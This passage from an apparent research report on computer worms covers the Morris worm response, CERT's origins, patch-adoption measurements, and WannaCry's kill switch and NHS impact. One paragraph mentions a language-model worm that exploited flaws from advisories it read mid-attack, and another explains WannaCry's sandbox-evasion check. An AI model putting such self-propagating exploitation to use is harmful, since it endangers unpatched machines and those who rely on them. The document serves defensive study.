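At 8:07 am, Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out how the finger attack operated and mailed his colleagues. They didn't read the message for more than 12 hours. Meanwhile, people at Purdue, MIT and Rochester independently discovered the same thing, nearly all around 6 or 7 in the evening. A mail fault kept Purdue's explanation from leaving the campus. Bill Sommerfeld at MIT rebuilt the attack in a harmless form and telephoned Berkeley with the result, but posted nothing until after midnight. Berkeley's new patches were then damaged in transit, and many sites did not get them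 until Friday.

Many administrators made things worse by turning off their mail service once they heard that the worm came by mail. This stopped only one of the worm's routes and cut the administrators off from the instructions for closing the others. It also cut off every site that relied on them to pass mail along. At the MIT Media Lab, Pascal Chesnais posted a notice at 3:10 am saying that the lab would accept no outside mail until somebody found a way of killing the virus and "telling everyone how to do it without using ...".

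Disconnecting completely from the network was simple and protected a site from outside infection, but a disconnected site could neither report what it found nor receive timely fixes. MIT and Berkeley kept their outside connections throughout, and Eichin and Rochlis credit this for the two universities' ability to work together.

A fix could be of little help even after it arrived. Staff at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, heard of the worm on Thursday morning and received their first patch only later that day. They had no Unix expert on site and had heard conflicting reports, so they could not easily tell which fixes worked or who had written them. Authorship mattered because an attacker could have sent out a false patch. When the MIT group telephoned Berkeley at 5:45 am on Friday to exchange code, they had some difficulty convincing the person who answered that they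 weren't the attacker.

### What reading the code achieved

The analysts had the worm only as machine code, about 60,000 bytes including data. Its author had disguised the text inside, such as the names of files it opened, by altering every character with the same constant. Two MIT students worked out the scheme on Thursday evening and had a program to decode the text by 9 pm. But the author had left the original names of the worm's routines in place, and many of them described what the routines did. The MIT team divided up the routines and rewrote them by hand in a readable programming language, using little more than a processor manual and a disassembler, which lists a program's machine instructions.

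They also tried to watch the worm run on two machines behind a filter. At first they couldn't infect their own target. They had to decompile enough of the program to learn what information it needed at the start, and they didn't have it running until about 3:40 am on Friday.

The most effective defences came before the worm was fully decompiled. Bostic's advice to rename the compiler required knowing only that the worm compiled itself, and Purdue found the directory trick by examining captured copies. Full decompilation was more useful for confirming that the worm had not altered files or left something behind to go off later, which nobody could be sure of until then.

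Taking the code apart also ruled out a false lead. The worm contained the address of a machine at Berkeley, and for a while the MIT group believed they saw traffic going there and replies coming back. The worm was meant to send one byte to that machine after roughly one infection in fifteen, but a coding error prevented it from ever doing so.

Eichin and Rochlis later rated the defences that people had tried:

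| Measure | Effect on the worm | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the network | Stopped it | Often high |
| Turn off mail | Failed | High, also for other sites |
| Patch the mail program | Worked only with other fixes | None |
| Repair the finger service | Worked only with other fixes | None |
| Replace weak passwords | Worked only with other fixes | Fell on people with weak passwords |
| Rename compiler and linker | Stopped it | Moderate |
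| Create the blocking directory | Stopped it | None |
| Set the worm's internal "quit" marker | Almost none | None |

The last measure shows the risk of acting on a partial reading of the code. Someone noticed early on that the worm contained a marker that would make it quit, and proposed setting it in advance on every machine. But the worm checked the marker only after it had collected its targets, attacked other machines and tried a first batch of passwords, so a copy that quit could already have spread.

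The decompiled program was far easier to alter than the original. Anyone who had it could add a destructive line or two and release the result while many machines were still unpatched. The MIT and Berkeley groups therefore published descriptions of how the worm worked but withheld the code. Jerry Saltzer, a professor at MIT, argued that they should release it once sites had had time to install the fixes. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, later concluded that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage.

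### One copy in seven

The worm deleted nothing, and people noticed it mainly because it slowed their machines severely. Its author had tried to prevent this by having each new copy check for another copy on the same machine. If it found one, one of the two, chosen at random, would quit. But one copy in seven, also chosen at random, skipped the check and never quit. Spafford suggests that the author wanted to defeat anyone who might run a fake copy to make the real ones stop.

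One permanent copy for every seven infections was far too many, because the worm attacked the same machines repeatedly. After ten infections, a machine had a 79 percent chance, or 1 − (6/7)^10, of having at least one permanent copy. One machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts through the finger service in one night, all from Cornell. If every attempt had succeeded, about 32 permanent copies would have been running on it.

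The check also failed in other ways. When several copies arrived within seconds of each other, only one could start listening for the rest, and the others stopped trying and became permanent too. A busy machine responded so slowly that copies failed to detect one another, so more of them survived and made the machine even busier. Even a copy randomly chosen to quit kept running for some time first.

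Within an hour of infection, the number of programs waiting to run on a gateway at the University of Utah rose to 100, compared with fewer than 10 on a normal night. On Princeton's main computer, the number reached 68 before the machine crashed. The extra copies also sped up the worm, since each one went through the targets in its own random order. In the growth equation for Slammer, this amounts to a higher scan rate for every infected machine. Eichin and Rochlis think the worm spread much faster than its author had expected, and that this led people to notice it and fight back.

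Even experts could misread this rule. In a draft that Eichin took to the post-mortem meeting on 8 November, he wrote that a copy made the check only one time in fifteen, which would have made nearly all copies permanent. The paper he and Rochlis finished in February has the correct figure.

Changing a single number before release would have made the worm much harder to detect. After release, Morris had no way to change that number. The worm had no update channel and no kill switch, and the one message it was written to send never left the machine. A program posing as another copy could have made some copies quit, but somebody would have had to run it on every infected machine, and it would not have worked on the permanent copies. Morris could have released a corrected version, but that would not have changed the copies already running. He could only warn people, and the warning that Sudduth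 sent for him went through the failed relay.

### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Accounts of the worm commonly say that it infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the Internet. On Thursday night, two MIT officials, James Bruce and Jeff Schiller, told a Boston television crew that the Internet had 60,000 machines and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis, whose colleagues supplied the figure, call the 10 percent "a pure guess". Reporters applied that percentage to the whole Internet. Some explained the calculation, while others wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines. In June 1989, a GAO report put the number at "up to 6,000".

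Other estimates are lower. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer at Harvard who was tracking the worm, told the post-mortem meeting that it had infected about 1,000 machines by 4 am on Thursday. The worm was still spreading then, so his figure is not a total for the outbreak. According to DARPA's memorandum, the worm had passed 1,000 machines four hours earlier. Spafford estimates that it infected less than 5 percent of machines in the end, or under 3,000.

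Reports from individual sites vary too much to settle how many machines were infected. At SRI, a research institute in California, staff shut down more than 120 machines in one centre and found between a third and a half of them infected. A message from Stanford claimed that the worm had got into most of about 2,500 Unix machines on campus. If that is right, Stanford alone had more infections than Stoll's early figure for the whole network, and Spafford's limit may be barely high enough. Nobody counted the infections across the network, and a rate guessed for one campus was a poor basis for a total. The lower estimates at least come from people who followed the outbreak across many sites, so a total of a few thousand seems somewhat more likely than 6,000.

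### The founding of CERT

More than 75 researchers and administrators met at the National Computer Security Center on 8 November. They agreed that an informal network of Unix experts who knew and trusted one another had stopped the worm, with little help from any official body. Their first recommendation was a permanent centre where administrators could report problems and get solutions at any hour. They also wanted telephone lines for distributing patches if the network failed, and a way to check that a patch was genuine. Eichin and Rochlis, who attended, found the recommendations hard to object to but doubted that they would work.

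DARPA set up such a centre soon afterwards, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It was the most lasting result of the outbreak. Spafford writes that a separate incident prompted the decision. On 29 November an intruder broke into a machine on Milnet, the military part of the Internet, and officials cut Milnet's links to the research network. Two days of rumours followed, partly because officials described the disconnection as a test. The plan for a centre may have been older. A Pentagon memorandum on the worm, which officials had discussed by telephone on 18 November, already mentions a prototype centre that the institute was starting for DARPA.

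CERT was to act as a switchboard, with volunteers from federal agencies and laboratories as its technical advisers. This kept much of the informal arrangement that had worked in November and gave people outside the circle of experts, such as the staff at Los Alamos, somewhere to call. At first CERT covered only Milnet and the research network Arpanet. Its staff hoped that the other networks would set up their own teams, but Spafford worried that rivalry between the teams might delay the next warning.

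## Patching before and during an outbreak

The experts who fought the Morris worm had to write patches while it was spreading. Microsoft had published a patch before each of the later worms, SQL Slammer, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya, appeared, but many owners of vulnerable machines had not installed it.

### How much warning owners had

On 24 July 2002, Microsoft published the patch for the flaw that Slammer used (MS02-039; Microsoft, 2002). The patch for Conficker's flaw followed on 23 October 2008 (MS08-067; Microsoft, 2008). The patch for the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya shared is dated 14 March 2017 (*MS17-010*; Microsoft, 2017).

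| Worm | Patch published | Worm appeared | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 days |
| Conficker | 23 October 2008 | about 21 November 2008 | about 29 days |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 days |
| NotPetya | 14 March 2017 | 27 June 2017 | 105 days |

It is uncertain how long owners had to patch before Conficker appeared. The worm seems more likely to have appeared in November 2008, but some accounts say October, which would have given owners eight days at most. On 27 October Microsoft still knew of no self-replicating attack on the flaw, so an October worm would have had to appear in the last few days of the month.

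Attackers can learn what a patch repairs by reading the security bulletin and comparing the old and new versions of the program. Microsoft warned in MS08-067 that somebody might build a worm using the flaw it had patched, and it already knew of a few targeted attacks. Detailed exploit code was on the Internet four days later. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that the MS17-010 patch came out about a month before EternalBlue, an exploit from the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked to the public. Owners then had roughly another month to install the patch before WannaCry used the exploit.

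### From a flaw to a repaired machine

A flaw stays on a machine until somebody writes a patch and the owner learns of the patch and installs it. Each step can cause a long delay.

Writing a patch can be quick. On 30 July 2002, the developers of OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts web connections, announced a serious flaw. Within minutes they released patches they had already prepared, and a repaired version followed an hour after the announcement. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, found that every major open-source vendor had an update ready within two days.

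However, a software maker can't start on a patch until it learns of the flaw. Schneier (2017), in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, cites a *Washington Post* report that the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years. The agency worried that others might use it too, but left the flaw unpatched throughout. Owners later had less than a thirtieth of that time to install the patch before WannaCry. After the outbreak, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly criticised governments for hoarding such flaws.

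Owners of vulnerable machines could miss the patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited. MCPmag's *Microsoft Puts Out 5 Security Bulletins Overnight* (2002) reported that the patch was in one of five bulletins Microsoft issued in a single night. The flaw affected SQL Server 2000 and MSDE 2000, a smaller database engine included in other Microsoft products, such as Visual Studio and the developer edition of Office. Microsoft added MSDE to the bulletin only the next day. Someone who had installed Visual Studio to write programs might not have thought of the machine as a database server or realized that a database bulletin was relevant.

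The patch was easy to install by the standards of the time. It required only a restart of the database service, and administrators could remove it. But the database also needed a separate fix to run normally, and Microsoft wanted customers to install that fix first. Administrators who installed the security patch first had to decline when the fix's installer offered to overwrite files, because accepting could undo the patch and leave the server vulnerable. Microsoft clarified the order in the bulletin on 31 January 2003, six days after the outbreak.

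### Why owners wait

Some owners have good reason to delay patching, because patches can be faulty. One of the five bulletins that night corrected a Windows Media Player patch from which Microsoft had accidentally left out a file. OpenSSL's first repair also had a fault, which let an attacker easily crash a server. The developers replaced it on 8 August, found that the replacement was hard to build, and issued another version the next day.

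Waiting to install a patch lowers the risk of installing a faulty one, because other people test it first, but raises the risk of a break-in as exploits circulate. In principle, the best time to install is when the two risks are equal. For a server exposed to the Internet, that may be within days. An owner may reasonably wait longer if the machine is hard to reach from outside and must keep running.

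Owners can sometimes protect a machine without a patch, but the alternatives may disable useful features or go unnoticed. Microsoft suggested that Windows users who couldn't install MS08-067 switch off the vulnerable service, but this would also stop them sharing files and printers. OpenSSL users could protect themselves with hardly any side effects by changing one setting to turn off an obsolete version of the encryption protocol. Of the 891 servers that Rescorla followed, no more than ten did this. More than 90 percent of the vendors' advisories didn't mention that only the old protocol was vulnerable, so most administrators probably didn't know about the option. Some vendors also told users to reinstall programs that the flaw did not affect, and Rescorla suspects that this put people off by making the job look bigger than it was.

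Other owners have no patch to install. By 2017, only customers who paid for custom support could get new updates for Windows XP. On the day WannaCry struck, Microsoft took what it called the "highly unusual step" of offering the patch to everyone with Windows XP, Windows 8 or Windows Server 2003 (*Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks*, 2017). Most people with those systems had been unable to get the patch during the 59 days since Microsoft released it for supported versions.

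### Repairs after Code Red

Moore and colleagues used Code Red to make an early measurement of how owners respond to a worm. Each day from 24 July 2001, five days after the main outbreak, to 28 August, they picked 10,000 addresses at random from the 359,000 that had been infected. They contacted each one to check whether its web server had the patch.

In the first week, the share of servers that were patched rose by an average of 1.5 percent a day. News media had covered the worm heavily and reported that it would probably return on 1 August, but by then only 32 percent of the servers were patched. The worm did return, and the share rose to 64 percent.

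By 14 August, owners had patched 66 percent of the servers in the United Kingdom and 60 percent in the United States, but only 20 percent in South Korea and 13 percent in China. Moore and colleagues blamed poor communication with countries where people did not speak English. Language can't be the whole explanation, since Germany reached 56 percent and Australia only 37. Universities and colleges did best, with 81 percent of .edu servers patched. Expertise did not guarantee a quick response, since the parts of the Internet with the most infected machines belonged to Microsoft.

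An important weakness of the survey is that the researchers could not always check the machine that had been infected, because many addresses passed from one machine to another. Between 2 and 16 August they saw two million addresses sending the worm, but never more than 143,000 in the same ten minutes. Many addresses also gave no answer, and the percentages cover only those that answered. Some of the machines that didn't answer may have been switched off or behind a filter.

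These gaps may explain why estimates of the remaining vulnerable population differ so much. If 32 percent of servers had the patch just before 1 August, 68 percent were still vulnerable. The worm infected about 275,000 addresses on the first day of its return, or 77 percent of the July total. Staniford and colleagues estimated from the worm's slower growth that less than 40 percent remained vulnerable. Disconnecting or filtering a machine would slow the worm just as patching would, but the machine would not count as patched in the survey. Machines that changed addresses during the day would be counted more than once, which would inflate the daily count of infections.

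Code Red may also have led owners to fix flaws that the worm did not use. Redmondmag's *Code Red: Blessing in Disguise?* (2001) reports a Netcraft survey in which the share of servers with administration pages open to the public fell from 35 percent in June to 10 percent in August. Netcraft concluded that many shops had patched their servers for the first time because of the worm, but it sold security tests of websites and so had an interest in that conclusion.

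### The same servers before and after a worm

Moore and colleagues began their survey only after the outbreak, so it can't show how many owners had patched in advance. Rescorla started earlier because Jeff Schiller of MIT told him about the OpenSSL flaw before it became public. Rescorla had his tests ready on the day of the announcement. Forty-five days later a worm called Slapper began to exploit the flaw, so he had measurements of the same servers from before and after an attack.

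He assembled his sample by searching Google for secure web pages containing each of 10,000 random dictionary words and keeping the 893 servers that reported using OpenSSL. Two administrators complained about his tests, so he dropped their machines. Twice a day he sent every remaining server a harmless message that a patched version would reject. He expected the servers' administrators to do better than most, because they had chosen security software and mostly ran Unix, whose users were reputed to be experienced.

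| Time after the announcement | Servers still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 84% |
| 1 week | 77% or 80% |
| 2 weeks | just over two thirds |
| 27 days | 60% |
| 45 days, when Slapper appeared | almost 60% |
| Projected level after Slapper | 32% or 33% |

(Rescorla's paper gives two figures for the first week and for the final level.)

Patching was quick at first and then almost stopped. Rescorla fitted the early measurements with the curve

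V(t) = 36 · e^(−0.11t) + 60

where V is the percentage of servers still vulnerable after t days. The first term describes the owners who responded, half of whom did so about every six days. The 60 is the level at which patching stalled. If nothing else had happened, waiting longer would have made little difference.

Slapper brought a second wave of repairs, which again largely finished within three weeks. The decay rate printed for this wave, 0.008 a day, is probably a misprint, because it would leave 55 percent of the servers vulnerable after a month. News of the worm spread through the same channels as news of the original flaw, so Rescorla doubted that many of these owners had missed the first announcement. He thought it more likely that they patched only once somebody had an exploit. He therefore divided administrators into three groups of roughly equal size: those who patch when they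 hear of a flaw, those who wait for an attack, and those who do neither. The last group included universities, government agencies and well-known Internet providers, so its servers were not all abandoned.

Who ran a server made a large difference to whether it was fixed. Rescorla grouped the servers by block of network addresses, as a rough guide to which ones had the same operator. In blocks with one to four servers in the sample, 71 percent were still vulnerable after 27 days, compared with 15 percent of the 69 sampled servers at Verio, a large hosting company. Verio and another host, SecureSites, each fixed many machines at once, which caused two visible drops in the curve. A third company, Alabanza, had fixed none of its servers by day 27 but fixed all of them after the worm appeared. A hosting company's decision could therefore protect or expose many customers at once.

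Servers that were already up to date were the most likely to get the new patch. About 70 percent of those with the latest OpenSSL version had it within four weeks, and none of those with the oldest versions did. As with the hosting companies, patching seems to have depended on whether somebody regularly looked after the machine.

This study covered one flaw in one kind of server, and its sample came from a search engine. Rescorla mentions an earlier study of another program, in which patching levelled off with 20 percent of machines still vulnerable, even though the researchers had warned some of the owners. The share left vulnerable probably varies a good deal from flaw to flaw. The jump in patching after an attack is easier to trust, since Moore and colleagues saw it too.

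### What is known about MS17-010

The evidence on patching before WannaCry is less direct, because it mostly describes which machines became infected. The Express Tribune reported data from the security-rating company BitSight on 160,000 infected computers. Windows 7 ran on 67 percent of them, but on fewer than half of all Windows PCs. Microsoft had offered a patch for Windows 7 since March.

WannaCry seems to have spread mainly through supported Windows machines whose owners had not installed an available patch. Early reports put much of the blame on Windows XP, including the XP machines in Britain's National Health Service, but in laboratory tests XP crashed before the worm could spread from it. Old, unsupported software was common, however. Bitsight's *Thousands organizations run majority of computers on outdated operating systems* reports that nearly 20 percent of the Windows computers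 it examined in March 2017 ran XP or Vista, and that neither had a patch. This appears to be wrong about Vista, which Microsoft lists among the systems that MS17-010 covers.

We still can't tell from the figures what share of Windows 7 machines had the patch. The worm may have worked better on that system than on others. Bitsight's *How the Impact of WannaCry Ransomware Was Felt Around the World* suggests that more Windows 10 machines had the patch because Windows 10 installed updates more automatically. That is plausible and would fit the low figure for Verio, but Bitsight did not measure it.

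After the WannaCry outbreak, Rapid7 (2017), a security company, still found many vulnerable devices on the Internet, although their owners had a strong reason to patch them. It also recorded a rise in scans of the port that WannaCry used, and most of those scans were looking for the flaw the worm exploited. Dark Reading's *Speed of Windows 10 adoption not affected by WannaCry* reports, from a poll of 400 IT professionals in the United States, that security teams were paying more attention to patching but only 13 percent of firms had sped up their move to Windows 10. An attack may be more likely to persuade people to install a patch than to replace an old system.

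NotPetya arrived 46 days after WannaCry. If Windows users had behaved like Rescorla's administrators, almost everyone who was going to patch in response to WannaCry would have done so by then, and perhaps a third of the machines would still have been vulnerable. Nobody can check this from NotPetya's victims, because the worm also used stolen credentials to reach patched machines.

### How many machines are open when the worm arrives

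The value of a lead depends on how quickly owners patch, and on how many never do. Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive the patch in every period of H days. The share still open after t days is

open(t) = 2^(−t/H)

With a half-life of 30 days, half of the machines are still vulnerable to a worm that arrives after 30 days, a quarter after 60 days, and 1.6 percent after 180 days. The next table compares this with a shorter half-life and with two cases in which a large group of owners does nothing until an attack.

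| Assumption | Open after 30 days | After 60 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone patches, half-life 30 days | 50% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Everyone patches, half-life 7 days | 5% | 0.3% | Almost none |
| 60% do nothing, the rest have a half-life of 30 days | 80% | 70% | 61% |
| Rescorla's fitted curve | 61% | 60% | 60% |

The number of owners who don't patch soon matters far more than how fast the others patch. On Rescorla's curve, an extra four months of warning hardly reduces the number of vulnerable machines.

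Microsoft published the patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited 185 days before the worm appeared. Suppose, only as an illustration, that 125,000 database servers were vulnerable when the patch came out and that owners had repaired 40 percent of them before the outbreak, leaving the 75,000 that the worm infected. If owners had instead patched half of the remaining vulnerable servers every 30 days, about 1,700 would have been left. The worm would also have spread more slowly, because fewer of its scans would have reached a vulnerable server. At Slammer's early scan rate, the number of infected machines would have doubled about every seven minutes instead of every ten seconds. The worm would have infected fewer than 300 machines by the time operators began to install filters, about an hour after its release.

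Patching in advance therefore helps even unpatched machines, by giving other defences time to work. Owners who wait for an attack before they patch don't help others in this way, and their own protection depends on hearing of the attack before it reaches them. Waiting was a reasonable risk with Slapper, and with Code Red when it returned, but Slammer spread too fast for it to work. The surge in patching after a worm that fast protects people only from later attacks on the same flaw.

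### If the lead shrinks

Somebody had to write and test an attack before releasing each of the four worms in this section, which usually gave computer owners weeks or months to patch. AI systems could shorten that period, since the language-model worm that Guan and colleagues built could already exploit flaws described in advisories it read during the attack.

Rescorla's measurements give a rough idea of the effect. One day after the OpenSSL announcement, 84 percent of the servers would have been vulnerable to an attack, compared with almost 60 percent when Slapper arrived 45 days after the announcement. The vulnerable population would have been about 40 percent larger, and a worm that scanned at random would have spread about 40 percent faster. This increase is serious, but it is limited because most of the owners who were exposed on the first day were still exposed when Slapper arrived.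 An early attack could make a larger difference now that many machines install updates automatically, because those machines would be protected two months later but still vulnerable before the update arrived.

Automation can also help defenders. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, for example, was a contest for AI systems that find and patch flaws. Such a system would have helped most against EternalBlue if it had found the flaw during the years when the NSA kept it secret. Once Microsoft had published MS17-010, writing patches faster would not have helped owners who had not installed it. If AI systems find many more flaws, administrators will also have more patches to read about, test and install, and they were already struggling with five in one night. Automatic installation would reach many of the owners who do nothing, but a faulty patch would then go to everyone at once.

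*Software is infrastructure* argues for preventing flaws by formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. A flaw that the proof rules out never needs a patch, so there is no patching delay. The method can't help with flaws that the specification overlooks, or with old software that people keep using unchanged, such as the copies of Windows XP still running in 2017.

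## WannaCry and its kill switch

On 12 May 2017, WannaCry began infecting Windows machines whose owners had not installed a two-month-old patch. That afternoon, Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that the worm tried to contact. He did not yet know what the address was for, but registering it halted most of the outbreak.

### How it spread

An infected machine tried to connect to others, both on its own network and at random Internet addresses, through the port that Windows uses for file sharing. If the other machine had the flaw, the worm used EternalBlue to install DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the same leaked NSA tools. It then used DoublePulsar to load and start a copy of itself, without anyone having to open a file. The exploit sometimes failed. *WannaCry* (2017), a report by Kryptos Logic, the security company where Hutchins worked, found that the worm gave up on an address after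 five attempts.

The new copy encrypted the machine's files, looked for more victims and displayed a ransom demand. Hugh Thompson, chief technology officer of the security company Symantec, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the ransom was $300 in bitcoin in the first week and $600 in the second (*Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record of Hugh Thompson*, 2017). He also described earlier versions that had hit a small number of targets between February and April. Those versions spread with stolen passwords, so the worm's creators made their most important change, adding the leaked exploit, before most people had heard of WannaCry.

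In December 2017 the US government declared North Korea responsible for WannaCry. On the same day, Kryptos Logic published a second report with the short title *WannaCry* (2017).

### Six and a half hours

The earliest firm trace of the outbreak is a lookup of the worm's domain name. According to Cisco Talos, a security research group, Cisco's lookup service first received a request for it at 07:24 UTC (8:24 am in Britain) on Friday 12 May. Talos's decoy machines recorded a rise in scanning shortly before 09:00 UTC. The worm may have started earlier, as Bizcommunity's *Evolution of the ransomware* reports that the security company Kaspersky found signs of it in network logs from 11 May.

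Hutchins recounts on MalwareTech that he was on holiday that Friday and got home from lunch at about 2:30 pm British time. He saw reports of hospitals in trouble across the country and got a copy of the worm from a fellow researcher. When he ran it on a test machine, it tried to contact a domain that nobody owned, and he promptly registered it. In *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino* (Neino, 2017), the chief executive of Kryptos Logic says the team found the check at about 10 am Eastern time (3 pm in Britain). The registration therefore came about six and a half hours after the first recorded lookup. It cost $10.69, according to a Guardian report quoted by BGR.

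For more than three hours, Hutchins did not know that he had stopped the worm. An analyst at Talos asked Hutchins for his copy and could not get it to do anything. At about 6:23 pm, Hutchins asked a colleague to check whether the worm would move on to other domains. Five minutes later the colleague told him, wrongly, that registering the domain had set off the encryption. Darien Huss of Proofpoint had just posted the opposite conclusion. Hutchins settled the question by running the worm with the domain reachable and then with the connection blocked, and it encrypted his test files only in the second run.

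These times roughly show how fast the worm grew. JD Supra's *U.S. House Holds Hearing on WannaCry* reports testimony that the worm infected 7,000 computers in its first hour. If that hour began at 07:24 UTC and the total had reached 300,000 by the time of the registration, the number of infected machines doubled about once an hour. If the total was 2 million, the highest estimate from Hutchins's company, it doubled about every 40 minutes. Either way, WannaCry was slower than Code Red and hundreds of times slower than Slammer. This left enough time for a researcher to intervene after returning from lunch.

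### The check in the code

Each copy first tried to open a page at one fixed web address. The domain name was a long string of characters, mostly from the top two rows of letters on the keyboard, and Talos thought it looked almost as if a person had typed it. If the attempt succeeded, the copy quit. Otherwise it installed itself as a Windows service, a program that starts whenever the machine does, then spread and encrypted files. Nobody owned the domain until that afternoon, so every attempt before then failed.

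There are two main explanations for this check. The Guardian described it as a deliberate switch, in case the creator wanted to stop the worm. Hutchins thought it was a badly designed defence against analysts, who often run malicious programs in a *sandbox*, a closed test environment. Some sandboxes answer every request for a web address, even one that does not exist. An answer from a domain that nobody owned would therefore reveal the sandbox, and the program could quit before the analyst learned much. Another malicious program, Necurs, looks up five random domains and quits if all five lead to the same numeric address.

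Both explanations imply that the author made a mistake. If the author wanted a private way to stop the worm, it was careless to let any stranger use it by buying a domain. If the author wanted to detect sandboxes, the worm should have generated new domain names each time, as Necurs does, because anyone can register a fixed name. The same few lines of code would serve either purpose, so the code alone doesn't show which one the author intended. Hutchins's explanation seems somewhat more likely because other malware is known to detect sandboxes this way.

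### What registering the domain did

Once the domain answered, any new copy that could reach it quit before it encrypted or infected anything. Copies already running did not check again until the machine restarted, so they could keep scanning for up to 24 hours, after which the program was set to stop until the next restart. They still broke into other machines, but the copies they started there quit at once, so most new victims infected nobody. This defence needed one domain and enough servers to answer for it, whereas the filters that Moore and colleagues had simulated for Code Red needed the largest Internet providers to take part.

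Machines the worm had already encrypted stayed encrypted. Paying the ransom was unlikely to help. In *WannaCry Paid Time Off*, Check Point Research found no apparent way for the criminals to tell which victim had paid, and doubted that they could decrypt the files at all.

The kill switch also did not protect machines that could not reach the domain. The check did not work through a proxy, an intermediate server that many organisations use for all their web traffic. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which issues security warnings, advised these organisations to set up an internal website that would answer in the domain's place. It also warned people not to block the domain. Blocking an address that malware contacts is normally sensible, but here it put users at greater risk, and Kryptos Logic suspected that some firewall operators and Internet providers had done it. Disconnecting from the Internet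 created the same risk if the worm was already inside an organisation's network.

### Counting the victims

Nobody knows how many machines WannaCry encrypted. Many of the figures come from the sinkhole, which received nothing until Hutchins registered the domain, so it could detect machines infected earlier only if they restarted and ran the check again.

According to MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017), the public live count was almost exact at first, but soon it also included visits from thousands of people who clicked on links to the domain that others had posted. The company could filter out these visits only later, when it exported the data.

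| Figure | What it measures | Source and method |
|---|---|---|
| More than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries | Infections after one day | Thompson; testimony gives no method |
| About 727,000 Internet addresses | Likely victims over two weeks | Kryptos Logic; filtered sinkhole records |
| 1 to 2 million systems | Machines possibly affected before the registration | Neino; estimate from the speed of later infections |
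| More than 60 million | Infection attempts stopped in the first month | Neino; sinkhole records |
| About 900 million | Attempts stopped by December 2017 | Kryptos Logic; sinkhole records |

The number of countries affected depends on the threshold. Kryptos Logic found traces of WannaCry in almost every country, but counted a measurable impact only in the 90 that had at least 1,000 different addresses each.

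As with Code Red, the number of addresses can differ from the number of machines. Hundreds of office computers may share one address, and Kryptos Logic thought this had hidden many victims. In May the company estimated that the worm had encrypted a few hundred thousand machines before the registration and broken into another 2 to 3 million afterwards without harming them. In June, Neino gave Congress a figure of 1 to 2 million machines before the registration, several times his company's earlier estimate. The lower estimate seems safer because it is closer to Symantec's figure.

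The 900 million is a count of connections and a poor guide to the number of machines. Each successful break-in produced a connection, as did each restart of an infected machine. The worm also attacked machines it had already infected. Because the switch prevented encryption, a vulnerable machine stayed usable and unpatched, and a neighbouring copy could break into it repeatedly instead of encrypting it once. One hospital on the US east coast accounted for about 275,000 stopped attempts in two days in June, and Neino thought it very likely that the hospital still didn't know.

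The sinkhole also missed many attacks, because an attack blocked before the worm ran would never have reached the domain. Symantec's software alone blocked WannaCry more than 22 million times on about 300,000 devices in the first few days.

Most published estimates of the damage WannaCry would have done without the switch come from Kryptos Logic. In May it suggested that the worm could plausibly have infected tens of millions of machines or more. In June, Neino said that the attempts stopped so far could have affected at least 10 to 15 million. The December report's estimate of the possible cost was tens of billions of dollars, compared with billions for the first few hours. These are guesses by the company that ran the sinkhole, and they rely heavily on counts from months when the switch kept owners from seeing ransom notes. The notes would have led many owners to patch or disconnect their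 machines sooner. Even so, the worm was still finding unpatched machines months later, so it had clearly not run out of targets on the first afternoon.

### The English health service

England's hospitals are WannaCry's best-documented victims, although the worm was not aimed at the National Health Service (NHS). The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, found in its *Investigation* (2017) that the attack affected at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. At 34 trusts, the worm locked staff out of their machines. The other 46 did not report infections but had to work without some systems, often because they had shut these down as a precaution or because they shared data with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 GP practices.

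Staff could not open patient records or send test results. The worm infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, and trusts disconnected others to protect them. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments, leaving out follow-up outpatient visits. It estimated the total at 19,494, using the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled.

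*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used hospital records to compare infected and uninfected trusts before, during and after the attack. Infected hospitals had about 6 percent fewer admissions that week and cancelled 13,500 more outpatient appointments than expected. The cancellation figure is compatible with the higher estimate because it excludes trusts that were disrupted but not infected. The researchers found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, although they call mortality a crude measure of harm.

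Ghafur and colleagues valued the lost hospital activity at £5.9 million, and estimated that it would have been £35 million if the worm had infected every trust to the same extent. The health department estimated £19 million in lost output, £0.5 million for extra IT support during the attack, and £73 million for recovering data and systems afterwards. To estimate lost output, the department assumed that the attack had disrupted 1 percent of all NHS services, while Ghafur and colleagues measured the change in activity, but only in hospitals. Recovery makes up about four fifths of the department's total, which suggests that a count of cancelled appointments misses most of the cost.

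All the infected organisations had Windows machines that were unpatched or no longer supported. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7. NHS Digital, the service's IT body, had asked trusts to install the patch on 17 March and again on 28 April, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had done so. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none passed. Correctly configured firewalls would have kept the worm out even where machines lacked the patch.

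*Protecting our digital medicine infrastructure* (Adams, Connor and Whittaker, 2019) describes one hospital that did much better. Its staff had patched more than 1,500 desktop computers in the weeks before the attack. The first calls reached its helpdesk at about 11:30 am, and staff shut down every system within 45 minutes. The worm infected 0.6 percent of the hospital's hardware.

Some trusts turned off their email, as many administrators had done during the Morris outbreak. NHS staff shared information on WhatsApp instead, and central advice against paying the ransom did not always arrive.

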